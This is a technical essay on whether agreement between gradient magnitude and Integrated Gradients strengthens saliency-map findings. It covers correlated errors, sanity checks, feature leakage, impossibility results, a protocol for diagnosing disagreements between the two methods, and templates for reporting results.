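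Psychologists have faced this problem with questionnaires. Two questionnaires can agree about a person because both measure the same trait, or because the person answers all questionnaires in the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore separated reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. They also asked that measures of different traits not agree closely, even if they use the same method.

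*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied this scheme to language models, using explanations based on concepts, which are patterns that a unit or direction inside the network responds to. Each faithfulness measure combined one way of altering a concept with one way of measuring the change in output. The measures had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 with each other, and pairs that shared an alteration or an output measure agreed more closely than other pairs. Correlations with measures of readability, a different property, were between 0 and 0.3. The extra agreement between pairs that share a component is not all error, because they may also measure more similar things, but it does not make the finding more secure.

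By Campbell and Fiske's standard, gradient magnitude and IG are more like two versions of one questionnaire than two different methods, so repeating a test with IG mostly checks reliability.

Wimsatt (1981), a philosopher of biology, made a similar argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He calls a result robust if several independent methods produce it, and warns of pseudo-robustness when the methods share a hidden assumption. One of his cases is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms. Many mathematical models predicted that it would rarely matter. Wimsatt traced much of this agreement to the models' shared simplifying assumption that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before they form new groups.

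Orzack and Sober (1993) were more sceptical. Criticising Richard Levins's work on model building in population biology, they argued that agreement among models is evidence of truth only if there is reason to think at least one of them is true. Otherwise the result may come from something the models share. Levins replied that modellers keep a plausible core and vary the doubtful simplifications around it, so agreement shows that the result comes from the core. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defended a conditional version of this, in which the result should follow if the core describes the real system, but evidence for the core has to come from elsewhere.

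Both methods assume that this network's gradients, with this target score and this perturbation, are a sound guide to what the output depends on. If that is true, agreement between the methods shows that the finding does not depend on where the tester takes the gradients or how they are scaled, but it does not test the assumption itself.

### How much a second pass adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that before any test a finding is as likely to be true as false. A test with gradient magnitude supports the finding 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the finding is true after one pass is

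$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

If the test with IG has the same pass rates and its errors are independent, a second pass raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

Now suppose the tests share most of their errors. Once gradient magnitude has passed, IG passes 95% of the time if the finding is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The probability after both passes is then

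$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

The second pass adds only three percentage points. These figures correspond to a correlation of 0.75 between the two tests' outcomes, whether the finding is true or false. If the correlation is $\rho$, a finding that passes with gradient magnitude also passes with IG with probability $0.8 + 0.2\rho$ if it is true and $0.2 + 0.8\rho$ if it is false.

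| Correlation between outcomes | IG also passes if the finding is true | IG also passes if the finding is false | Probability of the finding after two passes | Chance that IG fails after gradient magnitude passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0% |

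If IG fails after gradient magnitude has passed, the probability that the finding is true drops back to 0.5 in every row except the last. With a correlation of 0.75, for instance, this outcome has probability $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ for a true finding and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ for a false one. When the two methods share most of their errors, repeating the test with IG can therefore still expose a weak finding, but it rarely does, and a pass adds little evidence.

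The key unknown is the third column, which gives how often IG also supports a finding that gradient magnitude wrongly supported. A tester can learn something about this rate from cases with a known answer, such as a network with random weights or images with planted evidence. This is Campbell and Fiske's opposite check, since neither method should support a finding when there is nothing to find. Published experiments of this kind show that the rate depends on the type of error.

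### Maps that trace the image

A saliency map can mislead by copying the outlines of the image regardless of what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this with a randomised-model control, replacing the trained weights with random ones layer by layer from output to input. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

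The gradient map changed when layers were randomised, as it should, but the IG map of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute IG scores stayed well above zero, while that of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. IG therefore fails this check if the tester ranks parts by absolute value, but largely passes if the tester keeps the signs.

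In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks learned nothing general about digits. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but their IG maps still showed the digit clearly, though the signs of the attributions changed.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the surviving outlines to the multiplication by distance. They computed IG on an Inception network with and without that factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half as high. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

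They also repeated the check on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews. Both versions of IG changed almost completely when the weights changed. They attribute this to positive and negative scores cancelling when summed over each token's embedding dimensions. The contrast with the image results is weaker than it looks, because they used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. Rank correlation on images was near zero for both versions.

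Copying the image is therefore an error of IG that gradient magnitude mostly avoids, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence here. If a finding holds with both, and the gradient maps change when the weights are random, image outlines introduced by IG's multiplication cannot fully explain it. Whichever method was run first, adding IG to a gradient result does not give the same reassurance as adding gradient magnitude to an IG result.

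### Watermarks that the model may not use

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether saliency maps can reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs and added a pale, translucent watermark in three different ways:

1. In the confounded data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark, so it was a clue to the answer.
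2. In the balanced data, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it was no clue.
3. In the third version, none of the training pictures had it.

The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similarly confounded test pictures and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture.

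Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test picture with and without the watermark, using IG, Gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deconvolution, which changes how the network passes gradients back through its ReLUs. For each map they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean score of all pixels}}$$

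This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of which data the network was trained on. The table shows the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explained ($R^2$).

| Factor | Integrated Gradients | Range over the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test picture or absent | 64% | 45–67% |
| Confounded or balanced training data | 2% | 2–3% |
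| All three kinds of training data | 11% | 8–31% |

The last row is higher because the networks that had never seen the watermark gave it the highest scores. An edge filter, which does not use the network, also reacted to the watermark, whose presence explained 39% of the variation in the filter's ratio. Someone who saw all five methods highlight the watermark might conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. This would be right for the confounded networks but wrong for the others, and the methods' agreement could not be used to tell the two cases apart.

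Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, so their study does not show that both methods make this mistake. Part of the effect in IG comes from multiplying by the input. When they reversed the colour encoding, so that zero stood for the brightest pixels instead of the darkest, the pictures were unchanged but the watermark now lowered the IG ratio in the confounded and balanced networks. The zero baseline was now white, which was close to the pale watermark. Gradient magnitude doesn't multiply by the input, but neither does Deconvolution, which still highlighted the watermark under both encodings.

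A map can be faithful to a network's output without showing what the network learned in training. For networks that had never seen a watermark, AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should give it some weight. Clark and colleagues accept that a network trained on balanced data may also use the watermark's pixels, to subtract the watermark from the picture underneath. They compare the scores across networks trained on different data, but they don't compare them with how much the watermark changed the output for each picture. The result is therefore strong evidence against inferring a learned shortcut from agreeing maps, but weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe what the output depends on.

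### Large gradients on an uninformative block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) provides the clearest case of an error in both methods. It introduces a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. The digit appears at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

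Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues also tried IG, SmoothGrad, occlusion and two other methods on the same networks, and these highlighted the square too. For these five methods, they give example maps but no measured rate.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. A network that has to recognise a digit in either position stays sensitive to both positions, so the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Two results support this explanation. When the digit was always at the top, the gradient and IG maps highlighted only the digit. They also highlighted only the digit after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

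They also analysed a simpler dataset mathematically. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. They prove that a network with one hidden layer can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients on all five positions. IG with a baseline of zero would avoid this error, because the four unused positions equal the baseline and so score zero. In BlockMNIST the lines of the square are not zero, so multiplying by the input doesn't remove them. Whether the two methods share the error therefore depends on what fills the uninformative part of the input.

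One reply is that the gradient is working correctly. It measures how the output would change if the input changed, and drawing a digit over the square would change the output. Shah and colleagues grant that the behaviour looks natural in hindsight, but point out that people use saliency maps to find the parts of the input that mattered for a given prediction, and would wrongly conclude that the square was one of them.

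Another reply is that the square may have had some effect on the logit. To show that the square does not matter, Shah and colleagues checked that the predicted label stayed the same, but a logit can change without changing the label. Occlusion measures the output directly, and it highlighted the square too. The example maps do not show how large any such effect was.

This error could make both methods fail together in a perturbation test. If both maps rank pixels of the square highly, removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves part of the digit in place, and the output may hardly change. A tester could then conclude from the two methods' agreement that no small part of the image matters, even though the digit alone determines the class.

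For ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that kept only some of the pixels. They compared the accuracy after keeping the fraction $k$ with the largest gradients with the accuracy after keeping the same fraction with the smallest:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues found negative values for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when they kept less than about 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients held more information about the class. The values were positive for a simpler network on photographs of house numbers, and positive throughout for adversarially trained networks. As in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, the new network may use different evidence from the original. Shah and colleagues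 name this as the main limitation, and they built BlockMNIST partly to avoid it.

### Identical rankings from different maps

Even when both methods pass a perturbation test for good reasons, their agreement applies only to how they rank the features. Suppose three features score 9, 0.6 and 0.4 in one map and 3.5, 3.3 and 3.2 in another. Both maps add up to 10 and rank the features in the same order, so they get identical deletion, insertion and AOPC scores. But one feature accounts for 90% of the output in the first map, while all three contribute about equally in the second.

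*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports a case in which methods with similar ranking scores differed greatly on other measures. Its new variant of IG led the next-best method by an average of only 0.44% on three scores that depend on ranking alone. It was about 24% better at matching the outlines of objects, and its maps were about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input. The next-best method was usually another variant that weights features by their squared gradients, so the near-tie does not extend to ordinary IG. Localisation and stability are not measures of faithfulness, so these differences do not show which map is right, but they do show that two maps can score almost the same in a perturbation test and still give users different information.

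Comparing only rankings can therefore show that both methods find parts that matter, but not that they agree on how much each part matters. Checking the sizes of the attributions requires a measure such as infidelity.

### Agreement as a measure of quality

Some researchers have used agreement between maps to judge the quality of an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights in text classifiers with gradient scores and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. The rankings correlated only weakly, and they counted this against attention as an explanation.

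In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) objected to judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on two kinds of network, and in most cases none of the methods agreed with each other. If weak correlation with the others counts against attention, it counts equally against IG. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation and that researchers should use more direct tests.

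Their objection is convincing when nobody has validated the map that serves as the standard. It is weaker against the leave-one-out comparison, because deleting a word and running the model again directly measures how that deletion changes the output. A weak correlation therefore shows that attention weights are poor predictors of the effect of single deletions. It does not show how well they predict the effect of removing several words together.

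Scoring methods by agreement also has the flaw of rewarding duplication. IG with 100 steps and IG with 110 steps agree almost perfectly, whether or not either is faithful. If a tester ran five methods and four were variants of IG, a majority vote would return IG's answer. For the same reason, a high overlap between gradient magnitude and IG should not count in favour of either map.

### A limit on what the maps can reveal

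In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit on methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. If the class of models is flexible enough, scores from these methods can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output.

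A model with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take

$$f(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the IG score is 1 in both models. But at the input, a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $h$. The IG score measures the total change in output along the path, which doesn't determine how the output responds to small changes at the input.

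The theorems do not cover gradient magnitude, which is neither complete nor linear, but it is no better a guide here. The derivatives at the input are 1 for $f$ and −1 for $h$, so gradient magnitude is also 1 in both models. The two methods therefore agree exactly on both models, even though the models behave in opposite ways. Keeping the sign of the gradient would distinguish the models for very small changes to the input, but a network's slope can change just beyond the input, so the derivative does not determine the effect of larger changes.

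These worst-case results show that the method fails on some models in the class, but not that it usually fails on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question they want answered, then run the model repeatedly on relevant altered inputs. A perturbation test already does this for one question, so the change it measures is sound evidence about the effect of the tester's alterations, whether or not the two saliency maps agree.

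## What to do and report when the two methods disagree

When a finding holds with gradient magnitude but fails with Integrated Gradients (IG), the tester has to find out why before deciding what to report. The two methods measure different things, so often neither saliency map is wrong.

### Different questions about one prediction

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with data from a known formula, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise:

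$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples. The plain gradient gave $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ a score close to 1 whatever their values, while the IG scores varied with the values and shifted when the baseline changed from zero to the average input. The exact formula gives these scores at the input $(1, 2, 1, 1)$, where the output is 5:

| Map | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
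|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IG, average input $(0, 2, 0.5, 0.4)$ as baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

All three scores for $X_2$ are correct. A small increase in $X_2$ raises the output by the same amount, $X_2$ contributes 2 of the 5 points, and it contributes no more than an average input would.

Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because they differ in quality. They still consider the plain gradient unsuitable for explaining individual effects, because they expect an ideal method to score a linear model's features in proportion to coefficient times value. That standard suits questions about how much each feature contributes to a prediction, but someone who wants to know which feature's measurement error would most change the prediction needs the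 gradient.

The tester should reread the finding as it was written before the test. If the finding is that the model responds most to small changes in certain parts of the image, the gradient result is relevant. If it is that those parts account for most of the difference between the model's output on the image and on a blank image, the Integrated Gradients result is relevant. If it is only that the parts "matter", it is too vague to uphold when the methods disagree. The tester can replace it with a narrower claim, but should state that the wording changed after the results were known.

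### Finding the cause in steps

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for disagreements. The tester checks that both methods explain the same output in the same units, compares their baselines and definitions of a missing feature, and measures the numerical error of each. Only if all of these match do the methods count as substantively disagreeing. Gradient magnitude has no baseline, so it can never fully match IG under this protocol. Changing one ingredient at a time solves the problem:

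1. Confirm that both runs used the same examples, target score, units, $k$ and perturbation.
2. Double the number of IG steps until the ranking stops changing.
3. Repeat the perturbation test with gradient × (input − baseline), using the same rules for signs and aggregation as for IG.
4. Repeat it with the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the distance from the baseline.
5. Find the change at which the finding fails or reverses.

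In the three-feature example with a zero baseline, the multiplication swaps $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the averaging then raises $x_3$. Running the deletion test with zero replacement on all four maps shows which change affects the finding. Lower scores are better, and the random control scores 3.75.

| Map | Scores | Order of removal | Area under the curve | Beats random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 4, 1, 0 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3.92 | No |
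| Average gradient, not multiplied | 4, 1, 1.25 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 4.08 | No |
| Gradient × input | 2, 3, 0 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 3.58 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 3, 2.5 | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 3.42 | Yes |

The two maps that multiply by the input beat the random control, while the other two lose to it. The multiplication therefore changes the finding, even though the example also contains a saturated feature. Averaging along the path improves the score by 0.17 with the multiplication and worsens it by the same amount without it. Running both intermediate maps is worthwhile because a tester who ran only one could misjudge the effect of the path.

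The next table lists common causes and how to recognise them.

| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Parts with almost no gradient rank high under IG | Move such a part gradually towards the baseline and see whether the output starts to change |
| Input scale | The finding changes when the gradient is multiplied by the distance | Compare the rankings among parts at similar distances from the baseline |
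| Blind IG baseline | Parts close to their baseline values rank high under the gradient and near zero under IG | Repeat IG with a different kind of baseline |
| Too few steps | The completeness gap is above 5%, or the ranking changes when the steps double | Increase the number of steps |
| A perturbation that favours one method | The better method changes between zero replacement and small noise | Use a blur or a fill from neighbouring pixels |
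| Noisy gradients | The gradient ranking changes after a tiny change to the input | Average the gradient over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) |
| Too few examples | The interval for the interaction between finding and method includes zero | Add examples, or report the comparison as undecided |

Saturation and noisy gradients can both make an important part score low, but averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) helps only with noisy gradients. Sarpong and Commey give the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the derivative is only 0.034 although the output has risen by 0.993 from a zero baseline. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it only to 0.038, because nearly all the noisy copies are still on the flat part of the curve. IG gives the full 0.993. Noise is therefore the more likely cause of a disagreement if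 SmoothGrad brings the gradient's result close to that of IG, and saturation is more likely if SmoothGrad changes the result little.

Too few steps and a blind baseline are faults in the IG map, so the tester should correct them, repeat the test, and report both the original and the new result. Adjusting the settings until the methods agree may produce agreement by chance. The tester can guard against this by confirming the diagnosis on examples that weren't used to make it. Disagreements caused by input scale or saturation reflect real differences in what the two methods measure, so correcting the IG map will not remove them.

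### Models with a known answer

A tester who needs a single verdict can run both methods on a model for which the correct map is known. Planting a clue in the training data isn't always enough to establish that map, because the network may not use the clue. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images perfectly, and still did when only the edge objects remained, but its accuracy fell to chance when only the central objects remained. It had therefore ignored the central objects, which were half of the intended evidence.

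They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network receives images with four coloured patches on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each colour and picks the most common colour. Pixels of that colour count for the answer, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background has no effect. A saliency map passes if its $F_1$ score, which combines how much of the map is correct with how much of the ground truth it covers, is at least 0.5.

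IG and occlusion both failed with a black baseline, $(0, 0, 0)$, and passed with the true background colour, $(20, 20, 20)$. The two colours look almost identical to a person, but with a black baseline every background pixel differs from the baseline and can receive a score. Zhang and colleagues had also built the network to react erratically to unfamiliar colours, including black, as trained networks can. So before concluding that IG is the worse method for a given model, a tester should try a baseline that the model treats as empty.

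The study also tested perturbation scores. In the network with erratic reactions, the ranking of eight methods by insertion had a correlation of 0.02 with their ranking by the known answer, and the ranking by deletion had a correlation of 0.47. Without the erratic reactions, the correlations rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight methods. IG came seventh by the known answer but first on both insertion and deletion. The replacement value was black, and apparently so was the IG baseline. This pairing favours IG in a linear model.

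Zhang and colleagues' rankings do not include the plain gradient, and adding it would be difficult. Their colour detector's response peaks at its target colour with a kink, so the derivative at a pixel of exactly that colour depends on the software's convention for kinks. A tester who wants to compare the two methods needs a hand-built model with smooth responses.

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) compares the gradient with IG on trained networks, using images whose signal pixels are known. In the first three tasks, a four-pixel shape in an 8 × 8 image determines the class. The shape brightens its pixels in one task, multiplies the background noise in another, and appears at a random position and angle in the third. In the fourth task, a ResNet-18 decides whether metal or rubber objects dominate a rendered scene. The paper uses the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between each map's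 top region and the true region.

| Task | Overlap: gradient | Overlap: IG | Overlap: random | Deletion: gradient | Deletion: IG | Deletion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter shape | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.463 | 0.560 |
| Shape multiplies the noise | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.462 | 0.460 | 0.547 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.061 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.502 |
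| Metal or rubber | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

For the moving shape, IG's overlap with the signal is more than twice the gradient's. For the multiplied noise, the gradient does better than IG, which does worse than random. Katakam attributes this to the background noise, which determines the size of the gradients at the signal pixels. The better method on one artificial task therefore may not be the better one on another, and the known-answer model should resemble the real model.

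The deletion scores barely differ between the two methods. On the multiplied noise, IG beats random on deletion but not on overlap. Either the network also relied on background pixels, or IG scored well on deletion for some reason other than finding the signal. Katakam's experiment cannot separate these explanations because the known answer describes how the images were made, not what the trained network used. The first three networks had only 234 parameters each, and the results have no uncertainty intervals.

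### Planted shortcuts and conflicting contexts

For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from Bastings and colleagues that addresses this weakness by checking the model before judging the maps. Adapted to the two methods, it has four steps:

1. Add a particular word to the training texts so that its presence gives away the label.
2. Train the model, then insert the word into new texts and confirm that the prediction changes.
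3. Compute both maps for the texts in which it changed.
4. Compare how often each method ranks the planted word among the top $k$ tokens.

Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it shows, under controlled conditions, what the model relies on, which human annotations cannot do. Its result applies only to the kind of evidence planted. A method that finds one decisive word may still fail on a phrase whose words matter only in combination. The planted word's embedding should also be about as far from the IG baseline as those of ordinary words. Otherwise, IG's multiplication by distance from the baseline could determine which method does better.

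In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use conflicting facts instead. They ask a model where a Welsh football club has its headquarters and supply a passage that places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used what it learned in training. They tested five language models of up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets.

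The better method again depends on the question. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, the top five IG scores removed about 9% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. Feature ablation, a form of occlusion that replaces one token at a time with the padding token, removed about 20% in half of the cases. But IG was better at locating the answer word in the passage, with a median reciprocal rank of 0.310 (about third place), compared with 0.175 for ablation.

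The IG maps may be faithful despite the weak result on sources. A passage can influence the score of "Newport" even when the model rejects its claim, and a faithful map would then give the passage some weight. Sun and colleagues used only 10 IG steps and did not test gradient magnitude. A tester could add gradient magnitude to the framework and compare both methods on the question at hand.

When Sun and colleagues put two passages in the prompt, IG and ablation tended to favour the later passage and attention-based methods the earlier one. The pattern remained when they swapped the passages. If two methods disagree about which passage a model used, the tester should therefore repeat the comparison with the passages in the opposite order.

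### Occlusion as a third method

When no known-answer model is available, a method that uses no gradients, such as occlusion, can help. But occlusion has an advantage when the test alters the input in the same way, as in the study of AI-image detectors. Using different replacements for the occlusion map and the test reduces this advantage.

Occlusion should not be used to break the tie either. For example, let $f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, where either feature alone is enough for the full output. Removing one feature changes nothing, so occlusion scores both at zero, and the gradient is also zero. IG with a zero baseline gives each feature 0.5, and removing both lowers the output by 1. Two of the three methods therefore give the same result and miss both features. Occluding groups of features as well as single ones would reveal the redundancy.

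### Checking all the defensible settings

Changing the attribution method varies only one of the tester's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven at once in circuit discovery, a related field where researchers look for the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. The study tested GPT-2 Small on identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Every setting came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

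The grid had 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers.

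If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to claim $c$, the share of pairs that differ is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mahale then compared only combinations that shared a setting:

| Held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Fixing the discovery objective, the closest counterpart to the attribution method, hardly helped. Circuit size had the largest effect, although it resulted from the other settings and was not chosen directly. At equal size, random circuits led to different claims in 42.3% of pairs, so the discovered circuits carried information.

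These percentages cover one small model and one task, and they don't carry over to saliency maps. They also depend on the mix of settings. The rule for choosing a circuit's size removed 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency as the metric but almost none that used comprehensiveness, and the comprehensiveness combinations made up 52% of those left. The approach does carry over, though. Suppose a tester compares models A and B using gradient magnitude, IG with one baseline and IG with another, and runs each with two target scores, two perturbations and two values of $k$. That makes 24 combinations. Only eight use gradient magnitude, because it has no baseline and crossing it with both would count each result twice.

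Suppose A has the more faithful maps in 18 of 24 combinations, and the six exceptions all use gradient magnitude, four with zero replacement and two with a blur. Then 39% of all pairs of combinations disagree. The rate is also 39% among pairs with the same perturbation, but only 8% among pairs with the same attribution method. The attribution method is therefore the main source of disagreement, and the finding is method-specific.

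Mahale would accept a claim only if the most common conclusion held in a large enough share of combinations, with the threshold fixed in advance, and considers thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. In the example, A leads in 75% of combinations, below all three. This share measures how much the conclusion depends on the tester's choices, provided the grid contains only defensible settings. It is not the probability that the finding is true, because the combinations use the same models and can share the same errors.

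### Wording the result

"Results were similar with Integrated Gradients" leaves out which results were similar and how similar they were. A report should give the finding under each method, the interaction with its interval, and the margin. The following examples use invented figures for the gap between models A and B and a margin of 0.03.

For agreement, a report could say:

> Model A's maps were more faithful than model B's with both gradient magnitude (gap 0.11, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.14) and Integrated Gradients (0.10, 0.07 to 0.13). The gap changed by 0.01 between methods (−0.005 to 0.025), within the margin of 0.03 set in advance. Both methods use gradients, so this result does not extend to methods such as occlusion.

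For partial agreement:

> Model A led by 0.11 with gradient magnitude (95% interval 0.05 to 0.17). With Integrated Gradients it led by 0.04, but the interval includes zero (−0.02 to 0.10). The data therefore support a lead for model A only with gradient magnitude. The gap was 0.07 smaller with Integrated Gradients (0.01 to 0.13), so its size depends on the method.

For a reversal:

> Model A led with gradient magnitude (gap 0.11, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.17), and model B led with Integrated Gradients (gap 0.08, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.14). Model B also led with gradient × (input − baseline), which suggests that multiplying by the difference from the baseline caused the reversal. The order of the models depends on the saliency method, so this test does not establish which model has the more faithful maps.

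When the two methods give opposite verdicts, both results belong in the main text and the abstract. If the IG result appears only in an appendix, many readers will assume the gradient result holds for other saliency methods too.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution results, from the model and target score to known failure modes. It covers one attribution at a time, so a comparison needs a few additions:

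| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and target score | ResNet-50, log-probability of the predicted class |
| Parts, signs and aggregation | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels, absolute pixel scores summed over each patch |
| IG baselines | Black, and the average map over 50 training images |
| Steps and numerical error | 200 steps, largest completeness gap 3% |
| Perturbation, replacement value and $k$ | Blur, top 10% of patches |
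| Controls | Random patch order and maps from a randomised model, for each method |
| Examples and training runs | 1,000 test images, five training seeds per model |
| Comparison | Gap under each method, interaction with its interval, margin |
| Order of decisions | Which settings and claims changed after the first results |

Including the random control is important because readers can't tell whether a score is good without it. Sarpong and Commey's sample report for an image classifier, for example, gives an insertion score of 0.74 but no score for a random ordering. Publishing each example's drop in the target score for both methods lets readers recompute the interaction and apply their own margin.
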